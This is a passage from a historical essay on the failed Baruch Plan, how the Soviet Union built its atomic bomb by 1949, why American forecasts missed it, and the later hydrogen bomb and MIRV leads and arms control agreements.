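Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered with a plan that reversed Baruch's order. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic bombs and would destroy all existing ones within three months. Control would come afterwards. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

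The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* slightly overstates the deadlock when it says that neither side showed the least inclination to change its position over the next six months. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses documents from Stalin's own files that show a small Soviet change. In October 1946 a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation warned that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. The next month Molotov suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved. Holloway thinks Stalin needed a reasonable-looking alternative to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and he doesn't take the change as a sign that the Soviet leaders wanted an agreement. His reading fits a private conversation that October,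 in which the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wasn't interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

The Americans didn't consider concessions on the substance of the plan either. In his speech, Baruch didn't predict a long monopoly, but he set no date by which other countries had to accept the plan. His warning that "to delay may be to die" was about the time between a violation and its punishment. He held to the same terms until he resigned after the December vote. Holding to them made sense if American leverage would last, but much less sense if it was shrinking every month.

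On 30 December the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Five days earlier, physicists under Igor Kurchatov had started the first Soviet reactor. Wu suspects that Soviet negotiators may not have known how the bomb project was going, but that the people giving them orders did. She thinks the project's progress probably made Moscow more determined to hold its position, and that the Soviets probably saw an advantage in delay.

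The Soviet veto in the Security Council left the report without effect. The commission went on meeting, produced a second report in September 1947, and in May 1948 declared an impasse and asked to suspend its work. The General Assembly insisted that it continue, and agreed to a suspension only in November 1949, after the Soviet test. But according to the Department of Energy historians, the plan had already failed by early 1947.

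### Could an earlier offer have worked?

Some writers think the United States missed a real chance in the autumn of 1945. James Chace argues in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, an essay reposted by Omnilogy (2020), that the United States and the Soviet Union "might well have reached an agreement" if Washington had followed Stimson and Acheson's approach. Oppenheimer evidently thought at the time that the weeks mattered.

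Stimson's proposal would have reached Moscow about nine months before Baruch's, but its terms were also different. Stimson wanted to approach the Soviets directly and offer to stop making bombs as soon as they and the British agreed to do the same. Baruch went to a commission of twelve countries and offered to stop once a control system was working. If Stimson's proposal had succeeded, its terms might have mattered as much as its timing.

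The main reason for doubt, as Holloway points out, is that Stalin had launched his crash programme in August 1945. His government created the Special Committee, under the security chief Lavrentiy Beria, 22 days before Stimson signed his memorandum. Holloway also quotes Gromyko, who said about forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

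The publisher's summary of Craig and Radchenko's *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* makes the same argument. It says Stalin was sure that the Americans meant to use the bomb against his country, and would do anything to get his own. Truman was at first willing to consider cooperation, but found that pursuing it would ruin him politically, especially once news of Soviet atomic spies came out. According to a review in Times Higher Education, the book's deeper explanation is that neither government could accept even a 1 percent chance that the other would cheat. If that's right, the offer would have failed whatever its date, because no inspection system of the 1940s could have met that standard.

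The disagreement is about whether Stalin could still have changed his mind. His programme had no working reactor until 15 months after Stimson's memorandum, so stopping in autumn 1945 would have meant giving up much less than stopping later. The cables that Holloway discusses come mostly from the end of 1946 and can't show how Stalin would have answered a year earlier. Gromyko's recollection is also late, and he added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. Truman's letter to Baruch suggests that Stalin was right. An American offer to stop production at once would have tested that belief, but Baruch's offer gave Stalin no reason to drop it.

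Still, nobody has produced a document in which Stalin considers stopping, and the decision to start is on record. The evidence favours Holloway on whether an offer in September 1945 could have prevented a Soviet bomb. It bears less on Stimson's more modest hope, that the Soviets might have built their bomb more slowly and with less hostility.

To precede Stalin's crash programme, an offer would have had to be made during the war. According to Skorobogatov's review, Craig and Radchenko trace the split with Moscow to August 1943, when Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret from the Soviets. In 1944 Bush and Conant proposed a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with access to every atomic laboratory and plant in the world. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, according to OSTI. Even an offer in 1944 might have been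 too late to prevent a Soviet project altogether, since *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* points out that the Soviet Union first decided to build a bomb during the war. But the wartime effort was small, and Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

The end of the monopoly is therefore too late a deadline for an offer meant to stop a rival from building a weapon. The rival may commit itself long before it succeeds, and every month of work after that gives it more to lose by agreeing. Stalin's government set up its Special Committee five weeks after the first American test, four years before the monopoly ended.

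## How the Soviet Union built a bomb by August 1949 and why the forecasts missed it

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years and nine days after Stalin turned the project into a crash programme. By most estimates, spies inside the American project saved the Soviets one or two years. Stalin's willingness to put hundreds of thousands of people to work on the bomb in a ruined country probably saved more. A uranium shortage delayed them, but much less than Washington had counted on, and American analysts made their worst mistake over uranium.

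The Soviet bomb was late by Moscow's own schedule. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway says Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, first promised a bomb for 1947. Beria then had to tell Stalin that they would miss the date.

The table gives the best available figure for each cause. The figures can't be added up because the savings overlap. For example, a finished bomb design is of no use until there is plutonium to put in it.

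| Cause | Effect on the date of the first test |
|---|---|
| Knowing that a bomb works | No figure, but it set off the crash programme |
| The Smyth Report | No figure; at most one to two years of laboratory work for any one fact |
| Espionage | One to two years saved |
| German specialists | No figure; real help with uranium metal, little with the rest |
| Captured German uranium | About a year saved on the first experimental reactor |
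| Forced mobilisation | Perhaps two to five years saved, going by Groves's forecasts |
| Uranium shortage | No agreed figure; probably a year or more lost |

### Hiroshima and the Smyth Report

The Americans started their project without knowing whether a bomb was possible, and Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that the question stayed open until about 1943. After Hiroshima, Soviet physicists knew a bomb was possible. Two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had already calculated in 1941 that it would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, but the German invasion stopped their work.

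Hiroshima mattered even more for its effect on Stalin. In October 1941 a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that a bomb could be built within a few years. According to Holloway, Moscow did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Stalin approved a small research project in September 1942. In May 1945, when the Soviets already had detailed material from Los Alamos, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

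Stalin's government therefore had good evidence for almost four years that a bomb could be built, but made it the first priority only after the Americans had destroyed a city with one. This supports the case Franck and his colleagues made for not demonstrating the bomb, though nobody can say how many years keeping it secret would have gained.

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Groves's staff had allowed it to include only facts that a well-equipped laboratory could work out for itself within one to two years. No single fact could therefore save a laboratory more time than that, and because laboratories can work on several problems at once, the total time saved was less than the sum of the savings from each fact.

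The report was still very useful to the Soviets. Together with press articles and congressional testimony, it showed them how many plants they would need and the order of the processes. They could also learn something from what it left out. Soviet officials had it translated and distributed widely, which they could never do with stolen documents. Gordin thinks most of the information the Soviets needed came from open sources like these.

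### What the spies saved

The spies' most valuable information was a warning that plutonium would not work in the simplest kind of atomic bomb, which fires one piece of fissile material into another down a gun barrel. That design works with uranium-235, but plutonium gives off so many stray neutrons that the chain reaction starts while the pieces are still coming together, and the bomb blows itself apart with little effect. A plutonium bomb has to use implosion, in which a shell of explosives squeezes the plutonium from all sides at once.

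Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, both told the Soviets about this problem. Kurchatov's team had no plutonium to experiment on, so it could hardly have discovered the problem before its reactor was running. Hall's material was less substantial than Fuchs's, but OSTI calls it an important supplement and confirmation. Confirmation mattered a lot to Beria, who feared disinformation and set up parallel laboratories to check what the spies sent.

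Historians differ on how much the Soviets still had to do themselves. Gordin says the spies supplied the basic idea of implosion without formulas, and that none of the stolen documents gave a scale, so the Soviets didn't know how large to make their plants. Holloway thinks Fuchs supplied a rather detailed description of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, who ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos, told Holloway he and Kurchatov decided to copy that design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

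Most estimates of the time the Soviets saved by spying are between one and two years. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said Fuchs's spying had saved them between one and two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, a newspaper report of November 1950). Burr, citing Holloway, gives a year or two for Soviet intelligence as a whole, and the Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported estimates of about two years for all the spies together. Gordin gives a lower estimate and thinks the Soviets would have managed without spies "in not much longer". The list of known spies may also be incomplete, since *The New York Times* reported on a fourth, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

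If espionage saved the Soviets one to two years, they would have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without it. That is still about two to three years before mid-1953, the date the CIA thought most probable. Espionage would then explain why the monopoly lasted four years instead of five or six, but at most about half of the CIA's error.

### German scientists and German uranium

The Soviets took about 200 Germans to work on the project, including Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate in physics, and Nikolaus Riehl, whose company had made uranium metal for the German bomb project. Hertz and others worked beside the Black Sea on ways to separate uranium-235. Max Vollmer's group worked on heavy water, which can replace graphite in sustaining a reactor's chain reaction. Riehl's group made uranium metal at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. Lowenhaupt, in *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*,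 describes how he and other American and British intelligence officers followed the Germans by intercepting their letters home.

Only Riehl's work helped much with the first bomb. The bomb's plutonium came from a graphite reactor, and the Soviet Union had neither highly enriched uranium nor a working heavy-water reactor until 1951. After the test, the government made Riehl a Hero of Socialist Labour, the only German to receive that honour. Gordin describes the Germans as a backup in case the Soviet scientists failed.

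German uranium may have saved more time than the German scientists did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. American troops had removed about 1,000 tons from territory due to pass to the Soviets.

### Forced mobilisation

In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense. Soviet officials called the bomb Problem Number One in internal documents. The project had employed perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945. By 1951, according to official figures that Holloway cites, it involved more than 600,000. About half of them mined or prospected for uranium, including 200,000 in Eastern Europe. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the laboratories and plants.

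Many of these people had no choice. Prisoners mined uranium in Central Asia, and few of them ever went free, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's history of the project. Holloway writes in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* that the hurry also damaged the environment and the workers' health, and led to mistakes. He recalls that engineers had to shut down the first plutonium reactor for a year, though that is hard to fit into the roughly 14 months between its start in June 1948 and the August 1949 test.

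No historian has estimated how many years mobilisation saved the Soviet Union, but Groves's forecast of September 1945 gives a rough idea. He expected a bomb to take two to five years longer at a peacetime pace than with a major industrial effort. Stalin made a larger effort than Groves thought possible in a country that had lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

### The uranium monopoly that failed

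The United States tried to prolong its monopoly by controlling the supply of uranium. Groves's staff located the world's uranium in a secret survey, the Murray Hill Area project, and the Anglo-American Combined Development Trust then set about buying it. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) gives the Trust's two aims as supplying the Manhattan Project and keeping other countries, above all the Soviet Union, from building bombs. By the end of the war the Trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. From April 1946 Washington also restricted exports of equipment that could help the Soviets process uranium, such as vacuum pumps.

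At first the plan seemed to work. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders didn't know where their uranium would come from. They had access to one Czechoslovak mine, from which they expected little, and some undeveloped deposits in Central Asia. Gordin calls uranium the bottleneck of the Soviet project. If 100 tons of captured oxide really saved a year, the shortage must have delayed the project considerably in 1945 and 1946.

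But 97 percent of known uranium was a much smaller share of all uranium, because few people had looked for the metal before 1939, when its main use was as a yellow colouring for pottery. In 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany, and Holloway says most of the early project's uranium came from Eastern Europe. Steury puts more weight on deposits in the Urals, which the Soviets were also mining by 1946.

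The Soviets often had to use ore with only 1 or 2 percent uranium, while American analysts thought of high-grade ore as at least 50 percent. To get one ton of uranium, the Soviets had to dig up and process 50 to 100 tons of ore, where the Americans needed two at most. This was enormously expensive, but a government with a few hundred thousand miners and no need to make a profit could afford it. The Trust had made uranium expensive for the Soviets and mistakenly assumed that they would therefore be unable to get it.

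Gordin still thinks uranium is the right thing to control, because every bomb needs it and secrets always get out. He argues for regulating mines everywhere, as the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed in 1946. The Trust, by contrast, could only buy uranium outside Soviet territory and could not stop the Soviets from mining their own.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

By early 1947 American intelligence had evidence that the Soviets expected to have far more uranium than the Trust's figures allowed. In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin. He reported that a former I. G. Farben plant in Bitterfeld had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day and sending it to the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed the report and doubled the figure. The Soviets wanted 30 tons of distilled calcium a month.

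Calcium can turn a compound of uranium into the pure metal that a reactor needs. The reaction uses two atoms of calcium to free each atom of uranium, so calcium can produce up to about three times its own weight in uranium. Distilling the calcium removes traces of elements such as boron, which absorb neutrons and can stop a reactor from working.

*Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*, Lowenhaupt's first-hand account, describes how his section checked whether the calcium might have an ordinary use. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month, at only 95 percent purity, for radio valves. American firms made three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. Steury gives that figure as total American output, but Lowenhaupt is more likely to be right, because the largest American producer sold most of its calcium to the Atomic Energy Commission. Either way, no civilian industry used such pure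 calcium in anything like these quantities.

Later evidence supported the same conclusion. A source inside the plant supplied papers showing that three railway wagons of calcium had left for Elektrostal on 26 July 1947. Frank Spedding, an American expert on uranium metal, analysed samples that year and found them pure enough for a reactor. By 1948, Lowenhaupt writes, London and Washington knew as much about the Bitterfeld operation as the Russians did, from a British agent's monthly shipping records.

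Thirty tons of raw calcium a month would give about 25 tons after distillation, enough to produce 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal. On 1 June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to indicate two large plutonium reactors. But they estimated that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground, which would last less than four years at 60 tons a month. They concluded that the ore could not support so large a project, and that the project was going badly.

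The other possibility was that the ore estimate was wrong. It came from geological surveys made before the war, when hardly anyone was looking for uranium. The analysts even knew that a former director of the Czechoslovak mine was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts, later blamed "hubris". Steury suggests that people trained as scientists may have trusted published surveys more than secret agents' reports.

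Lowenhaupt says the analysts used the calcium evidence in their 1948 and 1949 estimates, mainly to conclude that the Soviets were working towards a plutonium bomb. But where it conflicted with the geological evidence, they relied on the geology. By mid-1949 the Soviets had received enough distilled calcium to make 1,500 tons of uranium metal, but the ore estimate put the probable figure at 850 tons and the maximum at 1,320. The analysts settled on an estimate of one reactor, of the size the Americans used.

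Even if ore had been as scarce as the analysts estimated, the shortage would have limited the size of the Soviet arsenal but done little to delay the first bomb. The analysts assumed that a ton of uranium would yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium in a reactor. At that rate, the roughly 6 kilograms in a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki would require 15 to 30 tons of uranium. A large reactor needed about 100 tons to start up. By the analysts' own count, the Soviets already had 514 tons of oxide, enough to fuel such a reactor several times over.

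In spring 1948 British and American officers planned to slow the Soviets down by having their agent at Bitterfeld add a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, in amounts too small for a routine analysis to detect. The plant then stopped distilling for about a year, the agent lost his nerve, and the Soviets tested their bomb before anyone had tried the sabotage. Lowenhaupt doubts that anyone can say how much the export controls slowed the Soviets.

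### The American timetable as a template

Steury thinks the analysts' basic mistake was to use the American project as a timetable for the Soviet one, as they did in June 1947. This ignored the help the Soviets had from spies, American publications, German specialists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The CIA maintained until at least 1950 that spying on the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviets.

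The criticism is fair in principle, but the American timetable closely matches one part of the Soviet project, the time from first reactor to first bomb test. The Americans started their first reactor on 2 December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 and a half months later. The first Soviet reactor started on 25 December 1946, and the same interval would put the Soviet test in early August 1949, three weeks before it took place.

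Some of this is luck, since the time the spies saved happened to cancel out the time the Soviets lost to poor ore and a faulty reactor. Still, it shows where the CIA's earliest dates went wrong. The analysts believed that the first Soviet reactor had started in the second half of 1947, at least six months later than it actually did, so they arrived at mid-1950.

A change in the Soviet purity requirements for calcium could have alerted the analysts to their error. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the plant at Bitterfeld requirements based on theory alone. In February 1947 they replaced these with much more realistic ones, which they could do because Kurchatov's reactor had been running since Christmas. The analysts noticed the change but attributed it to experiments with a small model of a reactor.

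The much larger error, in the most probable date of mid-1953, came from the three years the analysts added for obstacles. A March 1948 report assumed that export controls were working and that Soviet plants were short of equipment. The analysts also believed that the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever help the Soviets had from Germans and spies.

Gordin argues that Groves and the analysts identified the right obstacles, and that the uranium shortage, the ruined heavy industry and the needs of the civilian economy slowed the Soviets most. Physicists who predicted an early bomb because the science was easy got the date right but did not explain how the Soviets would overcome these obstacles. Groves and the others did not account for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to pay for the bomb and could take factories from Central and Eastern Europe.

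This is persuasive about Groves, who had no way to measure Stalin's determination in 1945. It is less persuasive about the later analysts, because by 1947 an order for 30 tons of pure calcium a month was a fairly direct measure of that determination. Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, made a similar complaint a month after the test, writing of an "almost total failure" and blaming uranium estimates based entirely on prewar geology.

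Houghton describes a vicious circle in which officials who thought they had years to spare saw no hurry to improve the intelligence behind that belief. The wartime atomic intelligence organisation had correctly judged in 1944 that Germany was far from a bomb, but Washington broke it up after the war and was slow to rebuild it. Of about 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949, none was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

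A government timing an offer by its rival's progress would have had its best warning in January 1947, a few weeks after the UN vote on the American plan. The calcium evidence showed that the Soviets were already building an industry to make a bomb, but not when they would have one.

### How Washington found out

The Americans nearly missed the test itself. In spring 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, discovered that nobody was watching for a Soviet explosion. Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb* recounts how he pressed the armed services to start monitoring. A panel under Oppenheimer had "grave doubts" that monitoring would work, because the debris from a distant bomb might be too fine to collect. Frederick Henriques, a scientist at a small company, Tracerlab, calculated that the hot debris would condense into larger particles, and American tests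 in the Pacific in 1948 confirmed this.

Regular flights with paper filters began in April 1949, less than five months before the Soviet test. If Kurchatov had kept to his first schedule, the monopoly could have ended in 1947 without the US government knowing.

The system had already produced 111 alarms, all from natural causes. On 3 September, an aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter with four times the radioactivity needed to trigger an alarm. Tracerlab's chemists separated the radioactive elements and used their rates of decay to work out when each had formed. They had all formed at the same moment, as they do in a bomb. Tracerlab dated the explosion to within an hour and identified a plutonium bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

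When Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, he didn't say when it had happened or how he knew. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed a confession in London, Truman ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to continue work on a hydrogen bomb (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). In April the interagency report NSC 68 called for massive military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. Gordin argues that the test gave a powerful new argument to people who had wanted such measures all along, including Strauss and the physicist Edward Teller, who had been working on the idea of a hydrogen bomb since the war.

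## Shorter leads in hydrogen bombs and multiple warheads, 1952–1975

In the 25 years after 1949, the United States beat the Soviet Union to a new kind of nuclear weapon twice more, first with the hydrogen bomb and then with the MIRV, a missile warhead that travels with several others and has its own target. Both times, some American advisers wanted to offer Moscow a test ban before the weapon was ready, but the government went ahead with the weapon. Yet the two countries signed three major nuclear agreements between 1963 and 1972, when the Americans no longer had a monopoly to trade.

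| Weapon and step | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb, counting the Soviet device of 1953 | 1 November 1952 | 12 August 1953 | 9 months |
| Hydrogen bomb, two-stage designs only | 1 November 1952 | 22 November 1955 | 3 years |
| MIRVs, first flight test | 16 August 1968 | summer 1973 | 5 years |
| MIRVs, first deployment | June 1970 | 1974 | about 4 years |

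The MIRV dates come from Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), except for the date of the first American deployment, which he puts in 1971 or 1972.

### What counts as a hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and needs a fission bomb to start it. In the design the Americans found in 1951, the fission bomb compresses and ignites a separate stage of fusion fuel, which designers can make very large. The first full test, on a Pacific island on 1 November 1952, released as much energy as 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 500 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb.

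The Soviet device of August 1953 had a different design, with layers of fusion fuel wrapped around a fission core. It got most of its energy from fission and was about one twenty-fifth as powerful as the American one. Its designers could not make it much more powerful, and the Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb until November 1955. The American lead was therefore nine months if the 1953 device counts as a hydrogen bomb and three years if it doesn't.

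Neither figure accounts for whether the weapons were usable. The American device of 1952 weighed about 80 tons, and officials expected to need another 18 months to stockpile hydrogen bombs. The Soviet device of 1953 was small enough for a bomber to carry. The United States was barely ahead, if at all, in weapons that an aircraft could deliver.

The American test may also have helped the Soviets catch up, because it showed them that a much better design existed. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the fallout may even have revealed the main secret, that the fusion fuel had burned under strong compression. Britain learned this from debris of the 1955 Soviet test that the Americans had shared. Soviet weapons scientists have denied learning anything from the American debris.

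### A ban before the first test

In October 1949, a few weeks after Truman announced the Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisory committee, led by Oppenheimer, whether to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee hoped the world could avoid developing one. Two members, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought it "highly probable" that existing instruments could detect another country's test, so the pledge could work without inspectors.

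McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took up this idea in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He pointed out that nobody could be sure of having a hydrogen bomb without testing one, and that the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic test would detect a much larger explosion. A ban on tests would also have let both countries continue their theoretical work. It would have needed no access to Soviet territory and no international authority like the one Baruch proposed in 1946, which the Soviets had rejected.

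Nobody put this idea to Truman. On 31 January 1950 he met his three advisers on the hydrogen bomb for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build one. They nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. Bundy blames the secrecy of the debate, in part, for how few options Truman was given. He also says that Oppenheimer had warned the diplomat George Kennan against proposing anything less strict than the 1946 plan, because it would cause too much dissent inside the government to be approved in time.

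Vannevar Bush revived the idea in spring 1952, when the first American test was six months away. He sat on a panel, chaired by Oppenheimer, that advised the State Department on disarmament. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record his suggestion on 6 May that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. Washington could then learn, without inspecting Soviet territory, whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush stressed that this was an illustration, not yet a firm proposal.

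John Ferguson, a State Department official, was doubtful because the United States had been telling the United Nations that disclosure and inspection had to come before disarmament. He said that an agreement requiring neither would lead many people to think they weren't essential. This position, designed for the 1946 negotiations, had become an obstacle to a simpler offer.

The panel then advised against the test, and Bush pressed the case privately with Acheson, by then secretary of state. Bush believed the first true hydrogen explosion would end the last chance to block these weapons. Acheson refused to try to change the plan. According to Bundy, Acheson thought its technical success and political support had made it irresistible, and Bundy thinks he was almost surely right. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. When someone suggested waiting until after the presidential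 election, Truman objected to letting politics affect national security, and the test took place three days before the vote. Oppenheimer's critics held the attempt against him at the 1954 hearings on his security clearance.

Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, thought Truman was right in 1950 to build the hydrogen bomb rather than renounce it alone. But he criticized the government for never examining a mutual ban, and so perhaps missing "a great opportunity for workable arms control". He didn't claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban or that it would have lasted. His caution is justified, since he found no sign that the Soviet government ever hesitated over the hydrogen bomb.

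But a refusal need not have harmed the Americans much. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed one of the two American weapons laboratories, later compared the two countries' tests and concluded that if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviets tested a hydrogen bomb, they would still have had time to match it, protected meanwhile by their larger stock of fission bombs. Bundy accepts the technical argument but objects that a Soviet breakthrough would have done serious political damage to any president who had held back alone. That objection is much weaker against Bush's idea, which was to delay testing a finished device for some months while Moscow considered an offer.

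The United States could offer a test ban that treated both countries alike only until its own test on 1 November 1952, nine months before the Soviets had any hydrogen bomb. After that, a ban would have left the United States with a proven design and the Soviet Union without one, which gave Moscow a good reason to refuse.

### MIRVs and the two bans of 1970

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several nuclear warheads and sends each one to a different target. MIRVs let a country deploy more warheads without building more missiles, and overwhelm a missile defence that has too few interceptors.

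President Johnson's administration began the American MIRV programme in 1965, partly in case the Soviets built a large missile defence. Moscow agreed in June 1968 to discuss strategic weapons, and American officials prepared a position that left room for a MIRV ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, approved it only after the first MIRV test on 16 August. Within days Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson had to postpone the talks. Raymond Garthoff, who helped prepare them, thinks that Johnson and his secretary of state would have been ready to propose a complete ban.

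Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 but did not open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) until November. The delay mattered because a MIRV ban required both countries to stop testing before either had tested enough to trust the weapon. Satellites and radar could observe test flights, but once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not see how many warheads it carried. By June 1969 the Americans had flown seven tests of one missile and planned 21 more over the next year.

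In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed that both sides freeze missile numbers and ban MIRVs and missile defences. Senator Edward Brooke and dozens of other members of Congress also wanted an early halt to MIRV testing. Nixon forbade Smith to put the plan to the Soviets. When the talks opened, the delegation had no authority even to ask the Soviets what they thought of a MIRV ban.

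In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memorandum of 13 March 1970, Spiers (1970) made the State Department's case for a ban. He admitted that the United States had already tested MIRVs enough to deploy them with confidence without another flight test. The Soviets might therefore refuse a ban that kept them from catching up.

In April both governments proposed a ban, and each left out the part that the other needed:

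| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | Inspectors on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | banned | allowed | banned | required |
| Soviet proposal | allowed | banned | banned | none |

The American proposal would have let the United States keep building and storing a weapon it had already tested, while barring the Soviet Union from testing one. The Soviet proposal would have let the Soviet Union finish its testing, and the United States would have had to rely on a promise about production that it could not check from outside.

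Kieninger argues that Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, designed the American proposal to fail. Congress wanted a ban, and the demand for inspectors let the White House offer one that Moscow was sure to reject. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, remembered Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something that only the Americans had. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes this and Kissinger's remark that the proposal would give Washington a "positive public posture".

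It is uncertain whether Moscow would have accepted a fairer proposal. A member of the American delegation told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even though a test ban would have left only the Americans with a tested MIRV. The delegation asked Washington to let it add a production ban to the American proposal, but Washington refused. Kissinger, however, wrote that the Soviets had ignored American hints to raise the subject, and they had indeed said nothing about MIRVs in the first round. Private remarks by officials are weak evidence of what the Soviet leaders would have signed, but the White House chose not to find out when it could easily have done so.

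### Was the MIRV lead worth keeping?

The argument for keeping the lead was based on the number of missiles. The United States had stopped adding to its long-range missiles in 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying some 200 new land-based ones a year, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, later called MIRVs the only feasible answer, because they were cheap and many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. With MIRVs, more American warheads would also survive a Soviet first strike. Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported plans to put MIRVs on 500 land-based missiles and 496 submarine missiles.

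Laird's argument is reasonable for the years in which only one side had MIRVs, but the State Department expected the Soviets to gain the advantage after that. Spiers pointed out that the largest Soviet missile could carry seven times the payload of the American Minuteman, so the Soviets could eventually fit it with many more warheads. He expected the United States to move ahead in the early 1970s, but warned that by the end of the decade the Soviets could have up to 3,300 warheads able to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos. By giving up a lead of a few years, the Americans could have kept the Soviets from using their advantage in payload.

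In June 1972 Kissinger was still confident enough to tell senators that the United States would keep its lead in the number of warheads for the five years of the first SALT agreement, even if the Soviets deployed MIRVs. He was right about the total, but by then he had little left to trade. In April 1973 he warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. In May, shortly before the Soviets began testing, he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop tests of MIRVs on land-based missiles. Brezhnev flatly refused the proposal, which would have let the Americans keep their own MIRVs. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

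In November 1974, at Vladivostok, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed to limit each side to 1,320 missile launchers with MIRVs, a number high enough for both to deploy the weapon on a huge scale. On 3 December, Kissinger told reporters that in 1969 and 1970 he should have considered "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully.

In *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), published on the blog Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon argues that everyone involved knew the consequences and preferred them to giving up MIRVs. He notes a memorandum of July 1970 that supports this view, in which Kissinger wrote to Nixon about the danger that Soviet MIRVs would pose to American missiles. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs a fateful decision that harmed American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept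 both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences.

### Agreements after the monopolies had ended

The Soviet Union had tested both atomic and hydrogen bombs well before it reached its first major nuclear agreement with the United States. The table shows how long each of the three agreements took, counting from the first public proposal and from the start of detailed negotiation.

| Agreement | First proposed | Detailed negotiation began | Signed | From proposal | From start of negotiation |
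|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | October 1958 | 5 August 1963 | 9 years 4 months | 4 years 9 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | August 1965 | 1 July 1968 | 9 years 8 months | 2 years 10 months |
| SALT I | January 1964 | November 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 8 years 4 months | 2 years 6 months |

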